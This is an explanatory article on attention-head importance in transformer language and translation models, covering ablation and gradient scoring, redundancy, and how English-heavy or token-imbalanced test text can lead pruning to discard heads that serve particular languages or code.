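# Attention heads that serve particular languages or code, and why English test text misses them

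## Attention heads and how their importance is measured

The transformer is the neural network design behind large language models and most machine translation systems. Each of its layers contains multiple attention heads, parallel units that move information from one position in a text to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. In 2019, two research groups showed that many heads could be removed from a trained model with hardly any loss of quality, which made removing heads an obvious way to make models smaller or faster. Researchers have often measured this loss on English text, but a head that contributes almost nothing to English prose may still matter for Hindi, a group of related languages or program code, and an English test would not show this.

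### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

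Information can pass from one position to another only through attention. From the running vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it may draw on (in text-generating models, the current one and everything before it). The comparison gives a weight for each position, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form:

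head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Heads differ in where the weight falls. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues found heads in translation models that put their largest weight on an adjacent token at least 90% of the time. They also found heads that link a verb to its subject or object, and one head in the first layer that tends to put its weight on the rarest words in the sentence.

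To study a single head, researchers multiply its output by a number g, the gate, before the outputs of all heads in the layer come together:

attention output = g₁·head₁ + g₂·head₂ + … + gₙ·headₙ

Each head's output passes through its own output matrix and is then multiplied by a number called a gate. With every gate at 1, the model runs as normal. A gate of 0 removes the head, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a value above 1 strengthens it. In some recent models, including Llama 3, several heads share keys and values, but each head keeps its own queries, so it can still have its own gate.

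Ablation, or masking, means switching off a head in a trained model to see what changes. Pruning means removing heads permanently, usually starting with the lowest ranked. Setting g to 0 is the most drastic form of ablation. Ferrando and colleagues list less drastic ones, such as replacing the head's output with its average over many texts or with its output on a different text. They warn that zeros can push a model into internal states far from those it reaches on real input, in which case some of the damage comes from the intervention itself. Both 2019 pruning studies nevertheless used zeros.

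### Loss, perplexity and two ways to score a head

Language models learn by predicting the next token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured a perplexity of 8.18 on English Wikipedia and 2.89 on Hindi Wikipedia for Aya-23-8B, an open model built for 23 languages. These two figures are not comparable and don't show that Aya is better at Hindi, because models often cut Hindi into more and smaller tokens than English, many of them easy to guess. Only the change in perplexity within one language,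 before and after an ablation, is informative.

The most direct measure of head importance follows from this. Take a body of text (the scoring corpus), compute the average loss L with all heads in place, set one gate to 0 and compute it again:

importance of head h = L(with g = 0) − L(with g = 1)

A large positive importance score means that the model predicts the scoring corpus much worse without the head. A score near zero means that the head hardly matters for that corpus, and a negative score means that the model predicts it better without the head. Because the score depends on the corpus, a different mix of languages can rank the same heads differently.

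This measure takes a lot of compute. Aya-23-8B has 1,024 heads, so it needs more than a thousand runs over the scoring corpus for each language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) tested heads in the same model using question answering instead of loss. He masked the 384 heads of the last twelve layers one at a time, and each time had the model answer the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. That required 384,000 answers for two languages and only part of the model. He says he stopped at the last layers to finish the project early.

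Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, proposed a cheaper substitute, the gradient score. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate, which tells how fast the loss changes when the gate moves slightly away from 1, and average its absolute size over the texts x in the scoring corpus:

I(h) = average over x of | ∂L(x) / ∂g |

This method needs less computation because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivatives for all gates in one backward pass. A single forward and backward pass over the corpus therefore scores every head, whether the model has a hundred or ten thousand.

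The gradient score estimates the effect of removing a head from the effect of a small change to its gate. If the loss changed linearly as the gate went from 1 to 0, the rise in loss would be exactly the negative of the derivative, so a derivative of −0.02 would mean that removing the head raises the loss by 0.02. Real loss curves are not linear, so the score is an approximation, and Ferrando and colleagues cite later work that found settings where linear estimates of this kind miss components that matter.

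The score uses the absolute value of the derivative because a head may help on one sentence and hurt on the next, and Michel and colleagues found that such cases otherwise cancelled out and spoiled the score. But with the absolute value, a head that consistently hurts can score as high as one that consistently helps. Liu and colleagues wanted only the heads whose removal raises the loss, so they changed the formula to count a text only if the derivative on it is negative.

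### The pruning results of 2019

The first two studies in this line of work measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences of a machine translation match those of a human reference translation.

Voita and colleagues used separate models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and pruned heads from the English–Russian models. Each model had 48 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Starting from the trained model, they gave every encoder head a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. Almost all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed. On data from the WMT translation competition, they could close 38 of the 48 gates and lose only 0.15 BLEU from the full model's score of about 29.6. On film subtitles, they could close 44 and lose 0.25. The subtitle sentences averaged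 eight tokens, compared with 24 for WMT, and Voita and colleagues call the WMT task more complex. The number of removable heads therefore depended on the kind of text, even within one language pair.

Michel and colleagues switched heads off while keeping the model's weights fixed. Their English-to-French translation model had 96 encoder heads. When they masked these one at a time, only 8 produced a statistically significant change in BLEU, and in half of those cases the score went up. They ran the same test on BERT, an English text model with 144 heads, which they had adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Again, removing most heads individually had little effect. When they removed many heads together, using the gradient score to choose them, they could prune about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell sharply.

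Each of these results comes from one language or one language pair. Michel and colleagues worried that their findings might hold only for the rather small test sets they had used, so they repeated the single-head ablations on a second set for each model. The effects of removing each head correlated at more than 0.5 between the two sets, and they concluded that the most important heads were "universally" important. However, both sets were in English for BERT and English–French for the translation model, so the check covered a change of genre but not a change of language.

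### Why removing one head at a time can mislead

Most heads in the French model could be removed individually, but only a fifth could be removed together. Part of the reason is surely that small losses add up. Another is that heads can be redundant. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing. Both therefore score zero, although the model fails when both are gone. The gradient score has the same problem, since it is also computed for each gate with all the other heads at full strength.

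Researchers have found several forms of this compensation in real models. An early case came from GPT-2 Small, an English model from OpenAI, on sentences where the next word should be a particular person's name. Three heads copy the name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how, when all three are removed, later heads contribute more to the right answer and make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred token. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer whose contribution grew. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the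 preferred token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for the Pythia models. They compared what a head adds directly to the logit of the correct token with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models. It was partial and varied widely from token to token, and some of it was a side effect of the step that rescales the running vector before the output. They argue that ablation is still useful because a few heads matter so much more than the others that even a large underestimate seldom moves them out of the top group.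 An underestimate is more likely to change the pruning decision for heads near the cut-off.

Models differ in how much their heads overlap in function. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports on models that take both pictures and text, and describes a group of heads that push the answer towards what the model learned in training and away from what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B the group had 21 heads. Of the answers that changed when all 21 were switched off, 85.5% could be changed only by switching off more than one. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

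In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted the gates of all heads together in each of four Llama 3 models, ten times from different random starting points. Across grammar, common-sense and mathematics tasks, 84% of heads counted as helpful or harmful in at least one run. On grammar, fewer than 2% were helpful in all ten. Different sets of heads could each perform the task, so the role of one head depended on which others were active. Mathematics was less flexible, with between 18% and 38% of heads helpful in all ten runs. One way to handle such overlap is to average a head's effect over many combinations of other heads, as Shapley values do, but this takes more computing time.

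Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the surviving heads could change. Some heads that had only attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Pruning 38 of the 48 heads therefore doesn't show that those 38 did nothing, since they may have done work that the other ten then learned to do.

### Language-specific and language-general heads

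Researchers can measure each head's importance separately for each language and compare the results. A head is language-specific if removing it harms the model's performance in one language much more than in the others. A language-general head ranks high in every language tested. Liu and colleagues, for instance, call a head language-specific if it is among the top 2% for a language, after excluding the heads that rank high for all languages.

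Whether a head is labelled general or language-specific depends on which languages were tested. Liu and colleagues scored Aya-23-8B on ten languages, not including Thai, so a head that is general across those ten may be of no use for Thai. With a fixed cut-off, adding a language can shorten the list of general heads but never lengthen it. Adding languages can also show that a head that seemed specific to Spanish in a test of English, Chinese and Spanish serves Portuguese and Italian equally well.

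Heads that seem to do nothing are the hardest to label. Naufil found some heads in Aya that he could mask without changing the results in English or Hindi. He suggests that they may serve a language he did not test, such as Japanese, respond to patterns missing from his 500 questions, or act as backups that matter only when other heads are missing. Ablating single heads in two languages does not show which explanation is right, and anyone who pruned the heads on that evidence could damage the model's Japanese without noticing.

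## How the language mix of the test text changes the ranking of heads

To prune a model, a researcher needs one importance score for each head. If the scoring corpus contains several languages, that score is an average over them, weighted by token count. A head that matters only for a language that is rare in the corpus can therefore rank last, even if removing it makes the model much worse in that language.

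### The mixture formula

The loss on a mixed corpus pools the tokens of all its languages. In the standard calculation, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives for perplexity, one adds up the log-likelihoods of all documents and divides by the total number of tokens. If w₁ is the first language's share of the tokens and L₁ the average loss per token in that language, then

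corpus loss = w₁·L₁ + w₂·L₂ + … + wₙ·Lₙ

Switching off a head changes the losses but not the shares. Subtracting the loss with the head from the loss without it gives

importance of h on the corpus = w₁·I₁(h) + w₂·I₂(h) + … + wₙ·Iₙ(h)

where I₁(h) is the importance of h on the text in the first language alone. For ablation this is exact.

The gradient score follows a similar formula with different weights. Michel and colleagues average over texts, so if the loss on each text is a per-token average, each language is weighted by its share of texts, not tokens. They also divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, so the result is no longer a simple weighted sum over languages. A change in the language mix can then move a head up or down the ranking just because the scores of other heads in its layer have changed.

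Take three invented heads. Head A matters only for English, head B only for Swahili, and head G a little for both.

| Head | Rise in loss per token, English | Rise in loss per token, Swahili | Score with 99% English tokens | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0198 | 0.010 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.250 |
| G | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

When 99% of the tokens are English, B ranks last and is pruned first. Pruning it raises corpus perplexity by only about 0.5% (exp(0.005) ≈ 1.005), but raises Swahili perplexity by about 65% (exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65). When the languages have equal shares, the ranking reverses and A is pruned first. B overtakes G once Swahili makes up just 2.4% of the tokens, and overtakes A at about 3.8%.

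Real corpora often fall below such thresholds. The training data for a multilingual experiment in *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) had 55 times as much English text as Yoruba text. A scoring corpus with only these two languages in that ratio would be 1.8% Yoruba, and a head like B that served Yoruba would still come last.

Even when every language has an equal share of the test text, a head that serves one language can rank too low if there are many languages. A head that serves one of n languages keeps only 1/n of its score, while a general head keeps all of it. With 42 languages, B would score 0.0119 and fall below G again. Choenni and Titov (2025) make the same point in *M-Wanda* about pruning individual weights, where averaging over languages may suppress signals that only some languages need. The formula also applies to domains, so a head in Llama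 2 can rank low on web text and high on code.

Compression methods that remove single weights also use sample text to decide which weights to remove. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) points out that this text was usually English. *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (Kurz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that calibrating with text in a given language generally gave the lowest perplexity in that language.

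### Equal numbers of sentences, unequal numbers of tokens

A test set with 500 sentences in each language does not weight the languages equally, because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while words in a script that was rare in the tokenizer's training text stay in small pieces.

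Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared token counts for 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The Llama 3 tokenizer needed 1.58 times as many tokens for French as for English, 2.63 times as many for Hindi and 8.50 times as many for Khmer. With the Gemma 3 tokenizer, the ratios were 1.34 for Hindi and 2.43 for Khmer. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, used a different set of 997 translated sentences and found a ratio of 2.56 for Hindi with Llama 3, close to Serval's figure. The ratios were 8.44 for Telugu and 15.13 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

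At these ratios, a corpus with equal numbers of English and Hindi sentences is 72% Hindi by tokens for Llama 3 and 57% for Gemma 3. If the second language in the invented example were Khmer and made up 1% of the sentences, it would make up 7.9% of the tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer, and B would rank first. With the Gemma 3 tokenizer, it would make up 2.4%, and B would still rank last, just behind G.

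This assumes that removing B raises the loss by 0.5 per Khmer token with either tokenizer, which may not be true. If removing B instead adds a fixed amount of loss per sentence, a tokenizer that splits Khmer more finely spreads that amount over more tokens. The increase per token then falls by the same factor as Khmer's token share rises, and the two cancel in the formula. Real heads probably fall somewhere in between, so a token ratio of 8.5 doesn't mean that a head's weight in the ranking goes up 8.5 times.

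Many researchers avoid the issue by giving each language the same number of tokens, but the amount of content then differs between languages. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, Pandhare and Dhoka (2026) cut Wikipedia articles into chunks of 256 tokens. With the Llama-3.2-1B tokenizer, an English word took 1.46 tokens on average and a Tamil word 11.6, so a chunk held about 175 English words or 22 Tamil words. A 22-word chunk is too short to show much of the effect of heads that track something over a paragraph.

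Better-balanced training data for tokenizers would reduce the differences between languages but not remove them. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers across 97 languages. Even with the same amount of data, vocabulary size and content, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same text.

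Token counts can also distort head scores that do not use the loss. One such score, confidence, averages a head's largest attention weight. *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) notes that confidence falls as sentences get longer, so heads will seem less confident on a language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens.

### Different baseline losses

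Languages also start from different losses. In Pandhare and Dhoka's measurements, the intact Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 10.2 on English and 2.3 on Tamil, or losses of 2.32 and 0.84 per token. Many easily guessed fragments lower the Tamil figure, as they do Aya's figure for Hindi. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had its lowest perplexity on Russian out of four languages tested, despite seeing very little Russian in training.

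Some of the difference comes from the languages themselves. A model's expected loss on a language is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest value any model can reach, plus a term for how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities. Entropy per token varies between languages and between tokenizers.

An ablation score subtracts the baseline loss, but the size of the changes can still differ between languages. If removing a head raised the loss by 10% in both languages, the head would score 0.23 in English and 0.08 in Tamil. The gradient score has a similar problem. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative is −0.75 at p = 0.25 and −0.01 at p = 0.99. Easily predicted fragments add almost nothing to any head's gradient score, so a language full of them will tend to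 give low scores for all heads.

### Too few sentences in the rare language

A corpus of 1,000 sentences with 1% Swahili has ten Swahili sentences. If the effect of removing a head varies from sentence to sentence with standard deviation s, the average over n sentences has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 0.3 and ten sentences, that is about 0.095. A head that does nothing for Swahili could easily get a Swahili score of 0.1 by chance, which is five times head A's real effect on English. This noise has little effect on the mixed-corpus average, because Swahili counts for only 1% of it. Giving Swahili half the weight to correct the imbalance would also make the noise's contribution fifty times larger, so the correction needs more Swahili text as well.

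It is hard to say how much more text is needed. *Apples to Apples?* compared English and German on translated sentences, drawing 15 samples at each of several sizes. The ranking of the two languages by loss was unstable with 1 to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. *HydraHead* (2026) ranked heads rather than languages. Its order of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, on a test of retrieving information from long texts, was already stable after about six samples. But a retrieval test depends on a few heads with very large effects. Ordinary text in a rare language gives weaker signals, so 500 sentences seems the safer guide.

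Pandhare and Dhoka also checked whether different samples of text led them to remove the same layers. They scored whole layers of three small models on five random draws of 150 text chunks each. For Llama and Gemma, every draw picked the same layers to remove. However, each single-language draw came from the same pool of 200 chunks, so the draws overlapped heavily and would agree more than independent samples.

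### Scoring each language separately

The most direct remedy is to score the heads separately in each language. With the gradient score, the amount of computation grows with the number of languages. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran forward and backward passes over hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia tokens for each of ten languages in Aya. With ablation, it also grows with the number of heads. Researchers must also know in advance which languages matter and find enough text in each. Once they have the ablation scores for each language, the mixture formula gives the ranking for any mix of those languages without running the model again.

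To prune, one still has to combine the separate scores into one ranking. Pandhare and Dhoka compare three rules, which work for heads as well as for layers:

mean score: s(h) = average over languages of I(h)

mean rank: s(h) = average over languages of r(h)

highest rank: s(h) = maximum over languages of r(h)

Here r(h) is the head's rank within a language, with higher numbers for more important heads. Pruning starts with the heads that have the lowest s(h). The last rule keeps any head that ranks high in at least one language.

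Each rule gives a different answer for the three invented heads. The mean score removes A first. The mean rank produces a three-way tie, because every head has an average rank of 2. The highest rank removes G first, because G never ranks above second, while A and B each rank first once. Removing G raises perplexity by 1.2% in both languages, while removing A raises it by 2.0% in English and not at all in Swahili. Removing either A or G first is reasonable.

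Ranks make languages with different loss scales comparable, but they discard the size of the effect. B's Swahili score could drop from 0.5 to 0.013 without changing any rank. In Pandhare and Dhoka's experiments on layers, no rule was best in every case. When they removed four or six layers from Gemma-2-2B, only the mean score avoided the damaging choices that came from using English scores alone. When they removed four layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mean rank did slightly better, with perplexity rising by an average of 18.9% over Hindi, Marathi and Tamil, against 20.4% for the mean score. Their layer score measures how much a layer turns the running vector and doesn't depend on the loss, so the mean score might do worse for head scores based on the loss.

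Keeping every head that ranks high in any language leaves fewer heads to prune. If the rule protects the top 20% for each of ten languages, it keeps between 20% and 100% of the heads, depending on how much the lists overlap. Noise in the rankings also makes the rule keep useless heads. A useless head with a 5% chance of ranking high by luck in one language has about a 40% chance of doing so in at least one of ten, if the errors are independent.

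Choenni and Titov try to limit this problem when pruning weights. They add a bonus for inputs whose activity differs between languages:

bonus = variance between languages / average variance within a language

A difference in activity between languages matters little if activity varies just as much within each language. The researcher also has to tune the size of the bonus. The full method, which includes other changes, lowered average perplexity by 2% to 7% across six models compared with the method it extends.

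No rule for combining scores across languages is guaranteed to protect a language that was left out. Pandhare and Dhoka combined scores from English, Hindi and Marathi and left Tamil out as a test. In Qwen and Gemma, the combined scores helped Tamil too. In Llama-3.2-1B, with two layers removed, they helped Hindi and Marathi, but Tamil perplexity was about 17.5 times as high as when the layers were chosen using English alone.

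### Reporting the worst-affected language

An average over languages can hide a failure in one of them, as the corpus average does with B. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) apply a principle from the philosopher John Rawls to argue for choosing the model whose performance on its weakest language is highest. For pruning, this means reporting the largest loss in any language alongside the average. In the Llama case above, perplexity rose by an average of 2,694% over the three Indian languages and by 6,572% in the worst-affected one.

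The worst-case figure is the most sensitive to a poor test set or a small sample, and it depends on which languages the researcher included. Percentage increases in perplexity are not quite comparable across languages, because they measure damage per token. A rise in loss of 0.1 nats per token raises perplexity by about 10.5% in any language. But total loss rises by 2.6 nats over an English sentence of 26 tokens, and by 22 nats over a Khmer translation with 8.5 times as many tokens.

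### Using translated text

Parallel text, which has the same sentences in every language, solves the unit problem. We sum the loss over each sentence instead of averaging it over tokens, and measure a head's importance as the rise in loss per sentence. *Apples to Apples?* tested the summed loss on 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages. The models' ranking by perplexity largely followed the number of tokens in the test text (a rank correlation of −0.93). The summed loss per sentence showed no significant correlation with the number of tokens, bytes or characters. This method still assumes that a sentence carries about the same information in every language, which linguists dispute.

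Parallel text is scarce, and many languages have none of good quality. FLORES-200, a widely used collection, has 3,001 sentences in 200 languages. The sentences average 21 words, so the English text has about 63,000 words, much less than Liu and colleagues used per language. Single sentences also cannot reveal heads that link distant paragraphs. Translations differ systematically from text originally written in the language, as *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) notes, so a head that handles idioms or local subject matter may score too low.

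Bad translations can also produce differences between languages that have nothing to do with the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines how translation errors and evaluation details skew multilingual results. On a test that models solved almost perfectly in English, GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French, and some models had a larger gap in French than in Swahili or Telugu. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain this, because French has plenty. In a study of attention heads, such errors would lower the baseline in one language, and the researcher could mistake the result for a property of the heads.

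## A translation model from five languages into English

Dedicated translation models learn from parallel text, so researchers can usually find a parallel test set. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) used one in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* to look for heads that matter for only one language pair (a source language plus a target language). They took a trained model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English, switched off its heads without retraining, and compared the effects. They concluded that the most important heads serve all five pairs, with a few exceptions.

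### Encoder heads and cross-attention heads

Bérard, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe the model in *A Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Model for Biomedical Data*. They built it to help people analyse writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, although only 9.2 million of the 368.4 million training sentence pairs were biomedical. The encoder has six layers of 16 heads, or 96 in total. The decoder, which generates the English translation one token at a time, has three layers. Each has 16 self-attention heads, which attend to the English generated so far, and 16 cross-attention heads.

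Cross-attention is how information gets from the source sentence into the translation. The query comes from the decoder's current position, while the keys and values come from the encoder's output for the source tokens:

cross-attention head = softmax(Q_decoder · K_encoderᵀ / √d) V_encoder

A cross-attention head's weights form a table with one row per English token and one column per source token. When the model is about to write "blue" in its translation of "la maison bleue", a cross-attention head that tracks word order might put most of its weight on "bleue", the last word. Kim and colleagues tested the 96 encoder heads and the 48 cross-attention heads, but not the decoder's 48 self-attention heads.

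They had first tried a smaller model, trained on TED talks in 20 source languages, and found very similar attention patterns for all of them. But a small model might lack the capacity for language-specific heads, so they moved to the larger one, which also covered fewer languages. For the main test they kept only talk sentences available in all five languages, 1,771 for development and 2,137 for the final test. BLEU therefore compares the English output with the same reference translations whatever the source language, which avoids much of the trouble with token counts.

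### Three scores based on attention weights

Kim and colleagues first tried scores that need no ablation. In these scores, αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i puts on position j. In an encoder head, i and j both run over the source tokens. In a cross-attention head, i runs over the m English tokens and j over the source tokens.

confidence = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ αᵢⱼ

Confidence, a measure from Voita and colleagues, is high for a head that puts most of its weight on a single token each time. A head that always puts all its weight on one token scores 1, and one that spreads its weight evenly over 20 tokens scores 0.05.

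variance = − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (μᵢ − j)², where μᵢ = Σⱼ j·αᵢⱼ

Here μᵢ is the average position that the head attends to from position i. The minus sign gives a head with a narrow focus a higher score. Unlike confidence, variance depends on the distance between the attended tokens. If a head splits its weight equally between two tokens, its confidence is 0.5 wherever they are, but the variance is 0.25 if they are neighbours and 100 if they are 20 positions apart.

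coverage = Σⱼ (Σᵢ αᵢⱼ)²

The inner sum is the total weight that source token j receives over the whole sentence. Kim and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of whether the head has attended to the whole input, but the printed formula gives a higher score when attention is concentrated on fewer tokens. With ten English tokens and five source tokens, the score is 20 if the weight is spread evenly over the source and 100 if all of it falls on one token. They flipped the sign of the variance so that a high score would mean an important head, but the coverage formula has no minus sign. This may be an error in the paper that isn't in their code.

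As printed, all three formulas give the highest possible score to a cross-attention head that always puts its full weight on the marker at the end of the source sentence, even though such a head may carry little information about the words. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) measures attention to such tokens in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. When the model translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, between 83% and 91% of all cross-attention weight went to the end marker, punctuation and language tags. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the share was 80% to 83%. These figures are averages over all heads, and they are uncertain because one passage of the paper gives a much higher share for ordinary words than its main results do. If the model of Bérard and colleagues behaves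 similarly, its attention patterns will look alike across languages partly because every source sentence ends with the same marker.

### Sequential backward selection

Kim and colleagues also ranked the heads by what happens to BLEU when they are gone. Their procedure, sequential backward selection, removes heads one after another:

1. Switch off each of the 96 encoder heads alone, translate the development set each time, and compute BLEU.
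2. Leave off the head whose absence lowers BLEU the least. This head gets the lowest rank.
3. Try each of the 95 remaining heads together with the one already off, and again leave off the one that costs the least.
4. Continue until no heads are left. The last one to go gets the highest rank.

The procedure accounts for some of the redundancy that makes single-head ablation misleading. Once one of two redundant heads is off, removing the other does much more damage, so it moves up the ranking. But the procedure never switches a head back on, so an early choice that looked harmless can make later choices worse. It also can't test all 2⁹⁶ combinations of heads.

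This still takes a lot of computation. Ranking the encoder heads takes 96 + 95 + … + 1 = 96 · 97 / 2 = 4,656 translations of the development set, or 8.2 million translated sentences. Ranking the cross-attention heads adds 1,176 translations of the set, and doing both for five language pairs brings the total to 29,160. Ablating each encoder head once would take only 96 translations of the set per pair.

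### Similar rankings, and two exceptions

Heatmaps of the heads looked the same for all five language pairs on each of the three attention scores. Confidence and variance mostly picked out the same heads, while coverage picked out different ones.

Kim and colleagues then removed heads, lowest ranked first, and tracked BLEU on the test set. They could remove about 30% of the encoder heads (roughly 29) or about 30% of the cross-attention heads (roughly 14) with little loss. Sequential backward selection gave the best results. Among the scores that take little compute, confidence worked best for encoder heads and coverage for cross-attention heads. All three methods did better than removing heads in random order, so coverage does find heads that matter, whichever sign the code gave it. The 30% figures are read from smoothed curves, which may hide small dips.

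They also compared ranking the heads separately for each language pair with using a single ranking for all five. The BLEU curves were very similar. A Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another, showed no significant difference for any pair or score. The lowest p-value was 0.137, for French encoder heads ranked by sequential backward selection.

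This test is weak here because it treats the BLEU scores along each curve as an unordered set, ignoring which scores belong to the same number of removed heads. Each set runs from the full score down to almost nothing, and that range hides a small gap between the curves. If BLEU fell in a straight line from 40 to 0 over 96 removals, and the language-specific ranking were one point better at every step, the p-value would be about 0.55. If BLEU instead stayed flat for the first 30% of removals, the p-value would be about 0.14, still not significant. The similarity of the curves is better evidence that a shared ranking works almost as well as language-specific ones for these five languages.

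Sequential backward selection ranked a few heads very differently from one language pair to another. The clearest case was cross-attention head 2,7 (layer 2, head 7), which came last for Korean but ranked quite high for the four European languages. Switching off this head alone raised BLEU by 0.03 for Korean and lowered it by up to 0.5 for the others. The Korean change is practically zero, so the head is useful only for the European languages. Encoder head 1,7 was very important for Korean and unimportant for Spanish, but Kim and colleagues don't report how much BLEU changes without it.

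Differences in rank alone are weak evidence that a head serves particular languages. Removing the first 30% of heads hardly changes BLEU, so tiny and probably random differences decide their order. An encoder head could shift by more than 20 places within that group without any difference in what it does. The drop of up to 0.5 for head 2,7 is more convincing, although Kim and colleagues give no significance test for single heads.

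### What changes when the output is not English

This experiment could make the heads look more general than they are, because the output is always English and four of the five source languages are European languages in Latin script. Korean, the fifth, made up 3.7% of the training sentences, and more than half of those were machine translations from English. It also had the lowest translation quality, with a BLEU of 21.3 on the IWSLT test sets, compared with 31.6 to 48.8 for the others. Both exceptions that Kim and colleagues describe involve Korean, which is consistent with the idea that a more varied set of languages would produce more exceptions.

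Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained three models on TED talks in English and 59 other languages. One model translated into English, one out of English, and one in both directions. Each had 48 encoder heads, 48 decoder self-attention heads and 48 cross-attention heads. They computed gradient scores for the heads on every language pair and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average over all combinations of two language pairs.

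| Heads | Into English, one-direction model | Out of English, one-direction model | Into English, two-way model | Out of English, two-way model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.898 | 0.813 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.959 | 0.771 | 0.948 | 0.810 |
| Cross-attention | 0.978 | 0.662 | 0.980 | 0.677 |

When the output is English, the head rankings agree closely across 59 source languages. This supports Kim and colleagues' result and suggests that their small choice of languages was not the main problem. When English is the source, agreement on the cross-attention heads falls to about 0.67. Each language has the same amount of training data in both directions, so noise from the small languages is unlikely to explain the gap. Chiang and colleagues think the output text largely determines which decoder heads matter. In their data, as in Kim and colleagues' test set, the English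 sentences are nearly the same whatever the source language.

The rankings agree less well at the top. When the one-direction model translated two source languages into English, their ten highest-ranked encoder heads overlapped by 68% on average. About three of the ten differed, although some of these may have ranked just below the cut-off. Among cross-attention heads, the overlap was 89% for translation into English and 59% for translation out of English.

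In the two-way model, the ranking of heads for translation into English also agreed poorly with the ranking for translation out of English, with average correlations of 0.44 for the encoder and 0.49 for the decoder. Pruning such a model on scores from one direction could easily remove heads needed for the other direction.

The differences between target languages follow language families to some extent. When Chiang and colleagues grouped languages by their decoder head scores, Japanese, Korean and the Chinese variants fell into one group, and Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Urdu and Burmese into another. They then continued training the models on groups chosen this way and, for comparison, on random groups. For the four languages with the least data, the groups based on head scores gave better results in six of eight comparisons. Most differences were between 0.5 and 1.5 BLEU, but for Galician the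 score-based group was 5.0 higher in one model and 2.1 lower in the other. The scores probably contain some information about which languages share heads, but they are not a reliable guide to choosing training data.

### Pruning and choosing heads by language

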